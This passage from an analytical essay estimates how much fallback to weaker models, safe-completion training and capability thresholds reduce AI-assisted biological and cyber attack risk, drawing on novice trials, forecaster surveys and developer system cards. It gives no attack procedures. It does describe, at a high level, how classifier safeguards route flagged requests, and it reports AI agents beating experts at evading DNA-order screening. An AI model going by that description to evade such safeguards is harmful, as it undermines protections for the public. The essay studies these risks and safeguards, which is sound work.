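| Group | Capable today | Capable with AI | Yearly attempts per million, today | Yearly attempts per million, with AI | Share of attempts today | Share of attempts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with PhDs | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 77% | 21% |
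| STEM graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 20% | 60% |
| Everyone else | 26,000 | 520,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 3% | 18% |

Biologists with PhDs are only a fifth of the people capable of an attack today, but Righetti thinks each is ten times as likely as a STEM graduate to attempt one, so they account for most of the risk. AI only doubles the number of capable PhD biologists, and nearly all the newly capable people belong to groups whose members rarely attempt attacks. The average capable person therefore becomes less likely to attempt one as the total grows.

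Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the rate of attempts in the two less expert groups, reasoning that more people will try something that looks achievable. Without that assumption, the gap would be wider still, and the risk would be about 4.4 times as high as today instead of seven times.

This assumption matters a great deal for partial access. With the inputs above, today's annual chance of an epidemic is 0.16%. Better laboratory success alone would raise it to 0.69%, more frequent attempts alone would raise it to 0.19%, and both together would raise it to 1.14%. About 42% of the added risk therefore arises only when laboratory success and attempts rise together. Righetti's simulations show the same pattern. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success of STEM graduates rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of attempts rises to one per million,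 but exceed 100,000 if both rise.

If the extra attempts are real, a measure that discouraged them without making the model less helpful would therefore remove nearly half of the added risk. But at least one reviewer considered assuming a higher rate of attempts and decided that it was too speculative.

Blocking AI help with the operational step could reduce risk, even though Righetti keeps that step's success rate the same with and without AI. He reasons that AI's help with planning is roughly offset because the people newly able to do the laboratory work are less capable on average than those who could already do it. Blocking the planning help would leave only the effect of their lower ability. If that halved the newcomers' operational success rate, from 26% to 13%, the annual chance would fall from 1.14% to 0.72%, removing about 42% of the added risk.

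Weaker laboratory help might also add much less risk than its strength suggests, because few attackers persist for long. Righetti estimates that of those who put in at least a month, 32% last three months, 8% a year and 4% two years, which resembles the heavy-tailed population of the previous section. A model that cut the time needed from two years to one would double the number who last long enough, while one that cut it to three months would multiply that number by eight. Righetti concludes that AI probably has to get novices through the work within three to six months to have a large effect. According to CSIS, a 153-person trial of models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on whether participants completed several stages of laboratory work.

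### What happens after an epidemic takes off

Righetti estimates that an attacker who makes and releases a virus has about a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, with a range of 10% to 40%. The attacker has to choose a virus that can spread widely, and it has to spread despite quarantines and other countermeasures.

Beyond that point, the disease spreads without further effort by the attacker. The number of deaths depends on the disease, how many people are immune and how governments respond, not on whether the attacker had full access to an AI system, a weakened version or none. Righetti therefore uses the same figure for deaths with and without AI, about 2.5 million, taken from the history of natural epidemics.

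Giving only partial access can therefore make an epidemic less likely, but not less deadly if it occurs. A limit that cut the annual chance of an epidemic from 1% to 0.5% would halve expected deaths.

Some harms instead add up attack by attack. If a limit halves the number of successful frauds, half as many people lose money, and losses shrink further if it also makes each fraud less convincing. Biological attacks that do not spread from person to person are closer to this pattern. Righetti cites a review of attacks from 1970 to 2019 that counted nine deaths. He calculates that such attacks would cause more than 1,000 expected deaths a year only if there were more than ten a year, each killing over a hundred people. By comparison, raising the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 300,000 people by half a percentage point would add 1,500 expected deaths a year.

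Take-off also makes halving access less effective if attacks are common. Suppose one epidemic does about as much damage as several at once. If attackers would cause one epidemic every hundred years on average, halving that rate halves the chance of an epidemic in a given year. If they would cause three a year, the chance of at least one is 95%, and halving the rate only reduces it to 78%. Righetti's estimates are well within the range where the reduction is close to proportional, but partial limits would be far less useful if there were many more attempts.

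The separation between probability and severity has an important exception. In a second scenario, AI also helps to find a virus more dangerous than those already known. The number of capable people stays at 981,000 and the annual chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but deaths per epidemic rise from 2.5 million to 10 million. Expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. Blocking only this kind of help would remove about a fifth of the probability that AI adds, but three quarters of the expected deaths. Access affects severity here by changing what the attacker chooses to release, and still has no effect once the epidemic is under way.

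Skill might affect severity in the same way even without new discoveries. One reviewer expected biologists with PhDs to be able to cause a hundred to a thousand times as much harm as STEM graduates. Righetti uses the same harm figure for every group but suggests that later work could vary it. If the reviewer is right, most of the people AI newly enables would cause much smaller outbreaks, and the model's estimate of the harm from giving them access is too high.

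Multiplying the 0.15% annual chance by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, not 2,000. The 2,000 is again the median of many simulations, while the 2.5 million seems to be an average, which rare, enormous epidemics pull upwards. A comparison of costs and benefits should use averages throughout. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale), the ranges Righetti gives imply averages about four times his medians. His estimate that AI adds $100 billion of harm a year is based on the medians, so it may be several times too low even if all his inputs are right.

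### Estimating something that has never happened

Nobody has yet deliberately caused an epidemic of this kind, so there is no record to check the model against. Waiting for a record would not help much, because the probability of ten years without such an epidemic is 98.5% if the annual chance is 0.15%, and still 90% if it is 1.05%.

The weakest input is the rate of attempts. Past cases suggested about 0.01 attempts a year per million STEM graduates, a comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggested 0.1, and some people surveyed gave answers as high as 100. Righetti thought some of the survey answers were unreasonable and settled on 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. Public records may also miss most attempts. Some experts told him that the true rate of intended attacks with one poison in the United States was more than thirty times the recorded rate.

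Righetti accepts most of this criticism. He notes that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions, and that some of the uncertainty may be impossible to remove. He replies that companies and governments have to decide about safeguards anyway, and will rely on assumptions when they do. A simple model makes those assumptions visible, and an online version lets anyone change them. The model also shows where the evidence is relatively good (the number of people with relevant training, the severity of epidemics) and where it is poor (motivation, and whether known viruses would spread).

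That reply is stronger for some purposes than for others. We don't need to know how common would-be attackers are to estimate what share of the added risk a limit removes. If people in every group were ten times as likely to try, the risk would be about ten times higher both with and without AI, and the share removed would be the same. The chance of take-off and the number of deaths also cancel out, provided AI doesn't change them.

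The estimate depends on how likely each group is to attempt an attack. If biologists with PhDs were no more likely to try than STEM graduates, AI would multiply the risk by about 19 instead of seven, and almost all of the increase would come from people without PhDs. Four reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and two thought they were more likely.

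Whether a limit is worth the burden it places on legitimate researchers depends on the size of the risk as well as the share of it that the limit removes. Righetti's range for the risk with AI and no safeguards is 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year.

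## What trials and forecasts say about biological risk

Righetti's estimates depend heavily on how many untrained people could do the laboratory work with AI's help. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tried to measure this in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that AI made no significant difference to how many finished. (Righetti is one of the authors.)

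### Novices in a real laboratory

Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. All participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions for achieving them. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

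Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with internet access but no AI (6.6%). AI did seem to help with one task, growing human cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. The gap in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was larger, and significant, among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, though that was one of several comparisons.

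AI users also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks, but this rarely led to a finished result. In the second core task, assembling pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong answers. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in the trial, an analysis they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gave 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). If AI had made each of three tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, independently of one another, completing all three would have been 2.9 times as likely. The trial therefore provides no evidence that small gains compound.

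### What the null result can and cannot show

The trial was too small to distinguish a moderate effect from none. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%.

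The result does make a very large effect unlikely for these people, these models and this amount of time. If full access with the classifiers off gave novices little help in 2025, then restricting access to the same models would have prevented little harm by novices, however well the restriction worked.

That conclusion cannot be assumed to hold in 2026, because models have improved and people have had more practice using them. A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, still relies on this trial for its evidence about novices in the laboratory, and no published laboratory trial appears to have used a 2026 model. The review also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Active Site recruited only novices, so its trial could not test this properly.

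The eight weeks consisted of 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help. A real attacker would have more time but would also face a harder job, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and did not require anyone to join the tasks into one continuous project.

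Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. They take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, but the evidence is weak. Heavier use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use could have helped a good deal or done slight harm. Participants also chose how much to use AI, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. We can therefore learn very little from this finding about what a cap on use would do.

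Active Site's trial compared full access with no access, so it didn't measure the effect of partial access. Adding a group that used a weakened or filtered model would measure it, but the groups would have to be large. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 25% succeed with full access. If a weakened model gave exactly half the benefit, 15% would succeed. Detecting the difference between 15% and 25% with 80% probability would take about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many per group as Active Site had.

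### The same generation of models at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much bigger effect on computer-based work in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most did a single task under one of the two conditions.

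Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so many participants were not getting the most out of them.

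This study came out in 2026 but used models from mid-2025, as the Active Site trial did, so newer models can't explain its larger effect. The most likely reason is that answering a question about laboratory work is easier than doing the work. How much easier is uncertain because the two intervals overlap. The increase in written accuracy could be as low as about 2.4-fold, and the laboratory estimate could be as high as 2.62. The written results also come from only ten people.

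AI made no clear difference in one set of problems. Every participant received the key published paper, and those with AI scored 53%, compared with 58% for those without. Zhang and colleagues think that giving everyone the paper removed most of AI's advantage. If so, limiting the AI would have achieved little on that task, because an ordinary publication provided much the same help. This evidence is weak, since an error in the participants' instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the scores.

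The study is less informative about safeguards. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no indication of trouble with the models' safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. But the participants were answering test questions, some of which the safeguards may not have been meant to block. People also don't always mention difficulties they got around.

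### From laboratory success to the risk of an outbreak

Even a perfect trial would not show how much more likely an epidemic becomes when more novices can do the work. To estimate this, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

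Respondents then imagined a repeat of the Active Site trial in 2026 with newer models and gave the risk they would expect after various results. In the 25% scenario below, only 5% of people without AI succeed. The last two columns are calculated from the medians.

| Novices with AI who complete the core tasks | Median risk of an outbreak | Risk if it rose in proportion to success | Added risk per extra percentage point of success |
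|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | – |
| 25% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.020 points |
| 50% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 0.022 points |

Multiplying success by five multiplies risk by only 2.3, and multiplying it by ten multiplies risk by 4.3. Total risk is therefore less than half what it would be if it rose in proportion to success. The added risk, however, is roughly proportional. Each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.02 percentage points of risk across the whole range, so risk rises in nearly a straight line from a floor of about 0.2%. That floor presumably represents accidents, and attacks by people who already have the skills.

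If a limit cut novices' success rate from 50% to 25%, the risk would fall from 1.3% to 0.7%. The limit would remove 56% of the success that AI adds and 60% of the risk that it adds. On the forecasters' figures, halving what AI adds to novices' abilities would therefore roughly halve the added risk.

This is the nearest thing to a measured response curve for biological risk, but it only connects novices' success to outbreaks. Nobody has measured how a given limit on the model changes their success. Suppose half of novices succeed with the full model. If 45% still succeed with a weakened version, the risk falls only to about 1.2%, and roughly a tenth of the added risk disappears. If novices need everything the full model offers, the weakened version might leave success at 5%, which would remove all of the added risk. Limits could therefore have a threshold effect on success even if risk rises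 in a straight line with success.

The numbers are also judgements about imagined results, not measurements. A forecaster who hears that 25% of novices succeeded might conclude that AI had also improved at planning and other work, and raise their risk estimate for that reason. Laboratory success would then look more dangerous than it is by itself. Respondents may instead have underestimated the danger if they assumed that real attackers would face the safeguards that Active Site had switched off. And people who answer several versions of one question may space their answers evenly only because that seems reasonable.

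### How much risk safeguards remove

An earlier survey by the institute asked about safeguards directly. It ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME, and covered 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's estimates of the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people:

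- 0.3% as a baseline.
- 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.
- 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus.
- 0.4% if AI enabled half of non-experts to do so, but a package of safeguards was in place.

(For comparison, Righetti summarises the possible rise for lone attackers alone as 0.1% to 0.6%.)

The experts expected the package to lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. AI had added 0.95 percentage points of risk, so they expected imperfect safeguards to remove 0.85 of those points, or about 89% of the added risk. TIME compares the 0.4% with 1.5%, which would imply 92%, but the 1.5% belongs to a different scenario.

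That 89% is not the effect of limiting AI alone. The package had these parts:

- Developers keep the parameters of the most capable models private, so that nobody can download them.
- Developers take measures against jailbreaks.
- Major economies require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

An attacker who gets past the AI safeguards may still be stopped by screening from getting the material, so screening reduces the risk that those safeguards leave. If the AI measures alone removed two thirds of the added risk and screening removed two thirds of the rest, one ninth would remain, which almost exactly matches the experts' figure of an 89% reduction. The experts may have had a quite different split in mind, and the same figure is possible if screening accounted for most of the reduction.

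The 89% figure overstates how much AI risk the package removes, because screening would also stop some attackers who never use AI. Suppose screening alone would lower the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%. With the whole package in place, AI would still add 0.2 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.95 without it, so the package would have removed 79% of AI's contribution.

Parts of the package also differ greatly from present conditions. Keeping the most capable models private stops attackers from using a downloaded model to avoid every other limit on AI, so the estimate doesn't apply if they can download one that is nearly as good. In the United States, many of the largest suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily, according to an open letter published by the biotechnology news outlet GEN. The signatories want the government to make screening and recordkeeping compulsory. Wormuth,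 who runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative and has signed such a letter, calls compulsory screening a practical and effective way to reduce the risk. Screening may have become harder since the survey, though. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents beat the median human expert in tests of evading it.

### How far to trust the forecasters

Before Active Site announced its results, Parry and colleagues asked all 77 respondents to predict them. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. In fact, 6.6% succeeded without AI and 5.2% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, while superforecasters came closest with 8% and 16%.

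Some of the forecasting error could be due to chance. If the true success rate without AI had been 12%, a group of 76 would produce five or fewer successes about one time in ten. But chance can't plausibly explain the error for the AI group. The forecasters clearly expected too many AI users to succeed, but it is less clear that they overestimated how much AI multiplies a novice's chances. Their two forecasts imply a factor of 2.25, which is just inside the interval that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks (0.69 to 2.35).

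Most experts in the earlier survey did not expect AI to match the top team of virologists on a test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after they answered. The institute's respondents have therefore underestimated how well AI does on tests and overestimated how well novices do with AI in a laboratory. The first error lowers estimates of future risk and the second raises them, and there is no reason to think they cancel out.

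People didn't change their minds much when they learned the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately started lower, at 0.18%, and ended at 0.10%. Their accuracy is a reason to give their estimates some extra weight, but predicting what novices can do in eight weeks is a different skill from predicting a rare disaster. First-round estimates varied widely, with a quarter of respondents putting the risk at 0.005% or below and a quarter putting it at 1% or above.

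The ranges narrowed in the second round, which Parry and colleagues attribute to respondents having seen both the trial results and each other's forecasts. The respondents may have been influenced more by each other's forecasts than by the trial results. The group now expects 7% of AI users to succeed if someone repeats the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. By their own estimates, then, the 25% and 50% scenarios are unlikely for years to come.

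Here too, shares of risk are probably more reliable than levels. But comparing the two surveys casts doubt on answers to hypothetical questions in general. In the first, the median expert said the risk would reach 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI then did so, but in the institute's next survey the median estimate for the same year was 0.3%, even though the new question counted more kinds of outbreak.

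The second survey had a different mix of respondents, who may have expected safeguards that the earlier experts left out, or decided that the test mattered less than it had seemed. Whatever the reason, the jump in risk that people predicted from a hypothetical advance did not appear in estimates made after the advance happened. The response curve and the 89% also rest on answers about hypothetical advances.

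## Answering sensitive requests with a weaker model

The forecasts do not show how much a given limit on a model would reduce what attackers can do. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 provides some evidence about one kind of limit. When someone asks Fable 5 about certain sensitive subjects, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic tested the underlying models on the same dangerous tasks, so we can estimate how much the switch reduces the help a user gets.

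### How the switch works

Claude Mythos 5 has the same parameters as Fable 5 but answers cybersecurity requests itself. At first, only the vetted cyber defenders in Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology filters off and the cybersecurity filters still on.

Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. A distilled copy could circulate without any safeguards, and attackers could use it to avoid the limits on the original.

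The cybersecurity filter has two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A lightweight detector monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps determine whether to block it. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Developers using the API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

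Opus 4.8 has its own filters, including a narrower one for biological and chemical weapons. Fable 5 therefore answers ordinary questions, Opus 4.8 answers dual-use questions, and neither should answer requests for help with a weapon.

Anthropic reports that the classifiers trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. The rate would have varied widely between users, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A biologist would have been switched to the weaker model constantly, while most other people would never have been. Nearly all the affected users were probably harmless. If one session in 10,000 involved serious misuse, and the classifiers caught every such session while flagging 5% of the total, one flagged session in 500 would involve serious misuse.

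Anthropic accepted this because a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the biology classifier, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly stay with Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement doesn't say how many it misses. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the change that helped legitimate users also helped attackers.

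Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. These are again company figures, reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). (If those two subjects made up all the blocks, about three quarters of the earlier blocks must have been for cybersecurity.)

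### Fallback on other models

Anthropic has since extended the method to its cheaper models, and the arrangement now differs by subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* gives the rules for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5:

| Subject | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
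| Some frontier AI development | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Extracting the model's private reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

Opus 5 is therefore too capable to be the fallback for risky cybersecurity requests, but Anthropic considers it weak enough to replace stronger models in biology. It makes sense to choose the fallback separately for each subject, because a model can be much weaker than the strongest models at one dangerous task and almost as capable at another.

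After a switch, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a document can trigger a switch even if the user's own words would not.

OpenAI used a similar method in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, its programming model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, it sent suspicious cybersecurity traffic to the older GPT-5.2 and expected this to affect a very small share of all traffic. OpenAI initially judged whole accounts but planned to move to judging individual requests in most cases. People doing legitimate security work could regain the stronger model by verifying their identity.

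For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes something closer to a refusal. It holds risky requests to the stronger versions for an extra check, and if the answer fails, the user gets nothing. Users may be able to retry with Luna, a weaker version that doesn't go through this check, but the system will not silently switch them. After many recent risky requests from one account, the check can also apply to everything sent from it, including unrelated questions. This makes it harder to hide a dangerous project among harmless-looking requests, but it also slows down a security researcher's ordinary requests, such as for help with a spreadsheet.

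### When a weaker answer is as good as a refusal

Let S be an attacker's chance of success with the strong model, W the chance with the fallback, and F the chance with the best freely available alternative, which might be an open-weight model or no AI at all. If the classifiers catch every dangerous request, the attacker uses whichever is better of the fallback and the free alternative. The share of marginal risk that the fallback removes is then

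(S − max(W, F)) / (S − F)

Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack each year, and 10% would succeed with the strong model but 2% with the free alternative. Releasing the strong model with no limits would raise successes from 20 to 100 a year.

| Fallback compared with the free alternative | Chance with fallback | Successes per year | Added successes prevented | Further successes a refusal would prevent |
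|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below | 1% | 20 | 80 of 80 | 0 |
| Equal | 2% | 20 | 80 of 80 | 0 |
| Above | 6% | 60 | 40 of 80 | 40 |

If the weaker model is no better than the free alternative, answering with it adds no risk beyond that alternative, and refusing would only deprive legitimate users of a useful answer. If it is better, the developer has to decide whether the benefit to those users is worth the harm it adds.

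Fallback also reduces the loss from wrongly flagging legitimate requests, so the developer can use a wider filter. Suppose a legitimate request is worth $10 when the strong model answers, $7 when the weaker one does and nothing when neither does. Wrongly flagging it costs $3 with a fallback and $10 with a refusal, so the developer can wrongly flag more than three times as many requests for the same total loss. A wider filter will usually catch more misuse. This is probably the best argument for fallback, and it applies even where the weaker model is somewhat better than the free alternative.

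The free alternative improves over time, so the amount of harm that no limit can prevent grows. If someone published an open-weight model that gave attackers a 6% chance of success, the fallback in the last row would again remove all the marginal risk, but only because the marginal risk had shrunk to 40 successes.

It also matters whether a developer's own older models count as alternatives. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8. That must be true if the classifiers work, because Opus 4.8 then answers those requests. This shows that releasing Fable 5 added little to the danger from models already on sale, but Opus 4.8 could still be more dangerous than what people could get elsewhere. In the last row of the table, the fallback adds no successes compared with itself and 40 compared with the free alternative.

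By August, the fallback for flagged biology requests had changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which Anthropic considers better at biology. Anyone could already use Opus 5 for biology without a fallback, so the change gave attackers nothing new. Any added risk came when Anthropic released Opus 5. A developer that compared each fallback only with its own latest public model could go from 2% to 10% in small steps without finding any added risk when it changed fallbacks.

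### The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8

Anthropic published results for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 with safeguards off. The last column shows how much lower Opus 4.8 scores, as a share of Mythos 5's score. This equals the share of marginal risk removed by using Opus 4.8 instead, if harm is proportional to the score and the free alternative would score zero.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share removed |
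|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known Firefox crashes into a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 90% |
| Stages of building an exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% | 49% |
| Causing a crash in patched open-source software, without hints | 80.0% | 61.5% | 23% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 7% |

Comparing the same two models gives figures from 7% to 90%, depending on the task. Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as the stronger model at reproducing flaws but much worse at turning them into finished attacks. On the Firefox test, it often gained partial control but failed to complete the exploit. An attacker who needs assistance with that last stage loses most of that help, while one who can already write exploits and needs help reproducing flaws loses very little.

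The free alternative would score above zero, since OpenAI's public model GPT-5.5 scored 34% on the Chrome test. Against that baseline, the fallback removes 38 of the 44 points that Mythos 5 adds, or 86%. GPT-5.5 was also tested with its safeguards off. The version people could use was probably less helpful to attackers, which would make 86% too high. None of these percentages is a forecast of attacks prevented. The Firefox test, for example, left out some of the defences a real browser has.

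The switch may also come partway through a task, and the user keeps whatever the strong model has done by then. On the Chrome test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Anthropic reports that its classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress in its cyber evaluations, so the model presumably used those early turns for preparation. This delay would matter much more in a field where the first few answers are the valuable ones.

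A fallback that affects only one part of an attack does less than these gaps suggest. Suppose an attack has three independent steps, and an attacker has a 10% chance of completing each one with the free alternative, 15% with the fallback and 20% with the strong model.

| Steps the fallback handles | Chance of completing the attack | Marginal risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80% | 0% |
| One | 0.60% | 29% |
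| All three | 0.34% | 66% |

The fallback is exactly halfway between the other two at each step. Using it for one step removes well under a third of the marginal risk, and using it for all three removes about two thirds. This favours classifiers that cover a whole subject, such as Fable 5's biology filter at launch, over ones that react only to the most alarming request.

### Thresholds for capability

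Developers decide which models need limits like these partly by sorting dangerous capability into levels. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- CB-2: the model can stand in for the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

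OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has capability levels called High and Critical. Roughly, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks today, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

These levels divide a continuous range of capability into steps. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judges that it falls short of CB-2, but says the second judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models. In one exercise, pairs of one biologist and one AI specialist used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist outperformed all three pairs with a plant disease specialist, which suggests that the model can replace some scarce expertise. But testers also found that it rarely produced original ideas and that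 it continued with plans in which it had already found mistakes.

Anthropic added the broad biology filter even though the model had not crossed CB-2. OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity while saying that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks (Fortune, 2026). So developers often act before they are sure that a model has reached a capability threshold.

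Critics want to make that early action a commitment by keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them. Their main argument is that developers will tend to judge uncertain cases as "not crossed", even if everyone is honest. A developer can conclude that a model hasn't crossed CB-2 by pointing to one missing ability, but showing that it has requires evidence that the model could help a team through the whole process, which nobody can ethically test. Any extra protection in uncertain cases will then depend on the developer's goodwill. Warning levels could instead depend on things a developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish part of a task with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct the model.

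There is a reasonable case for having only a few levels. Each level is a commitment that outsiders can check, and each can come with a definite set of safeguards. More levels would create more borderline cases to argue about, and the measurements behind them would still be proxies for real attacks. A model might cross a warning level because it speeds up planning, even though planning was never what held attackers back. Developers would then burden legitimate researchers without preventing any harm. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 also shows that a developer can add protections early without a formal rule, although it could withdraw them just as freely.

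Which side is right depends mostly on how harm rises with capability. If harm jumps at CB-2, safeguards just below it achieve little, and the two-level scheme is about right. If harm rises steadily, a model 95% of the way to the threshold is nearly as dangerous as one that reaches it, yet the framework may not require the stronger safeguards. Forecasts of outbreak risk rose almost in a straight line with novices' success, which supports warning levels, at least for known pathogens. Fallback strengthens the case, since early safeguards burden legitimate users less if they still get an answer.

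A model's capability level also doesn't determine who should have access to it. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it might have Critical cyber capability. Three days later, it gave vetted users access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer risky requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that both decisions fell under the same framework, which covers how capable a model is, not who gets to use it.

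### Partial answers from the same model

A developer can also weaken the answer without switching to a weaker model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., OpenAI, 2025) describes a training method for this. Earlier models learned to comply or refuse according to what the user seemed to want. That works badly for dual-use questions, where an honest student and an attacker may use the same words. Safe-completion training instead grades the model on its answer. The model may explain a subject in general terms, leave out details that would help someone cause harm, and suggest a safer alternative.

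The training reward was a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so an answer that was either dangerous or unhelpful received little reward.

The researchers compared GPT-5, which they trained this way, with the older o3. They also compared two versions of one model that differed only in safety training. They counted unsafe answers and graded how harmful each one was. The new method made answers to dual-use questions safer, reduced the severity of the remaining failures and made the model more helpful.

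Grading unsafe answers by severity matters because a simple count can hide most of the benefit of using a weaker model. Suppose a stronger and a weaker model each give ten unsafe answers per thousand requests. Four of the stronger model's unsafe answers contain seriously dangerous detail, compared with one of the weaker model's. Both have a failure rate of 1%, but the weaker model gives attackers much less help.

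The formula for fallback also applies to partial answers, where W is the attacker's chance of success after reading one. An answer limited to what any textbook contains removes all the marginal risk on that question. But people can ask again, and ten general answers, each harmless alone, might together supply the detail that the model left out of the first. OpenAI's graders judged the severity of answers, so their results don't show how much an attacker could accomplish with a long series of them.

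### Smaller versions first

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early test of whether a weaker version is safer. OpenAI was worried about uses such as fake news, so it published only the smallest version in February, then versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions. OpenAI reported these scores out of 10:

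| Parameters | Credibility | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

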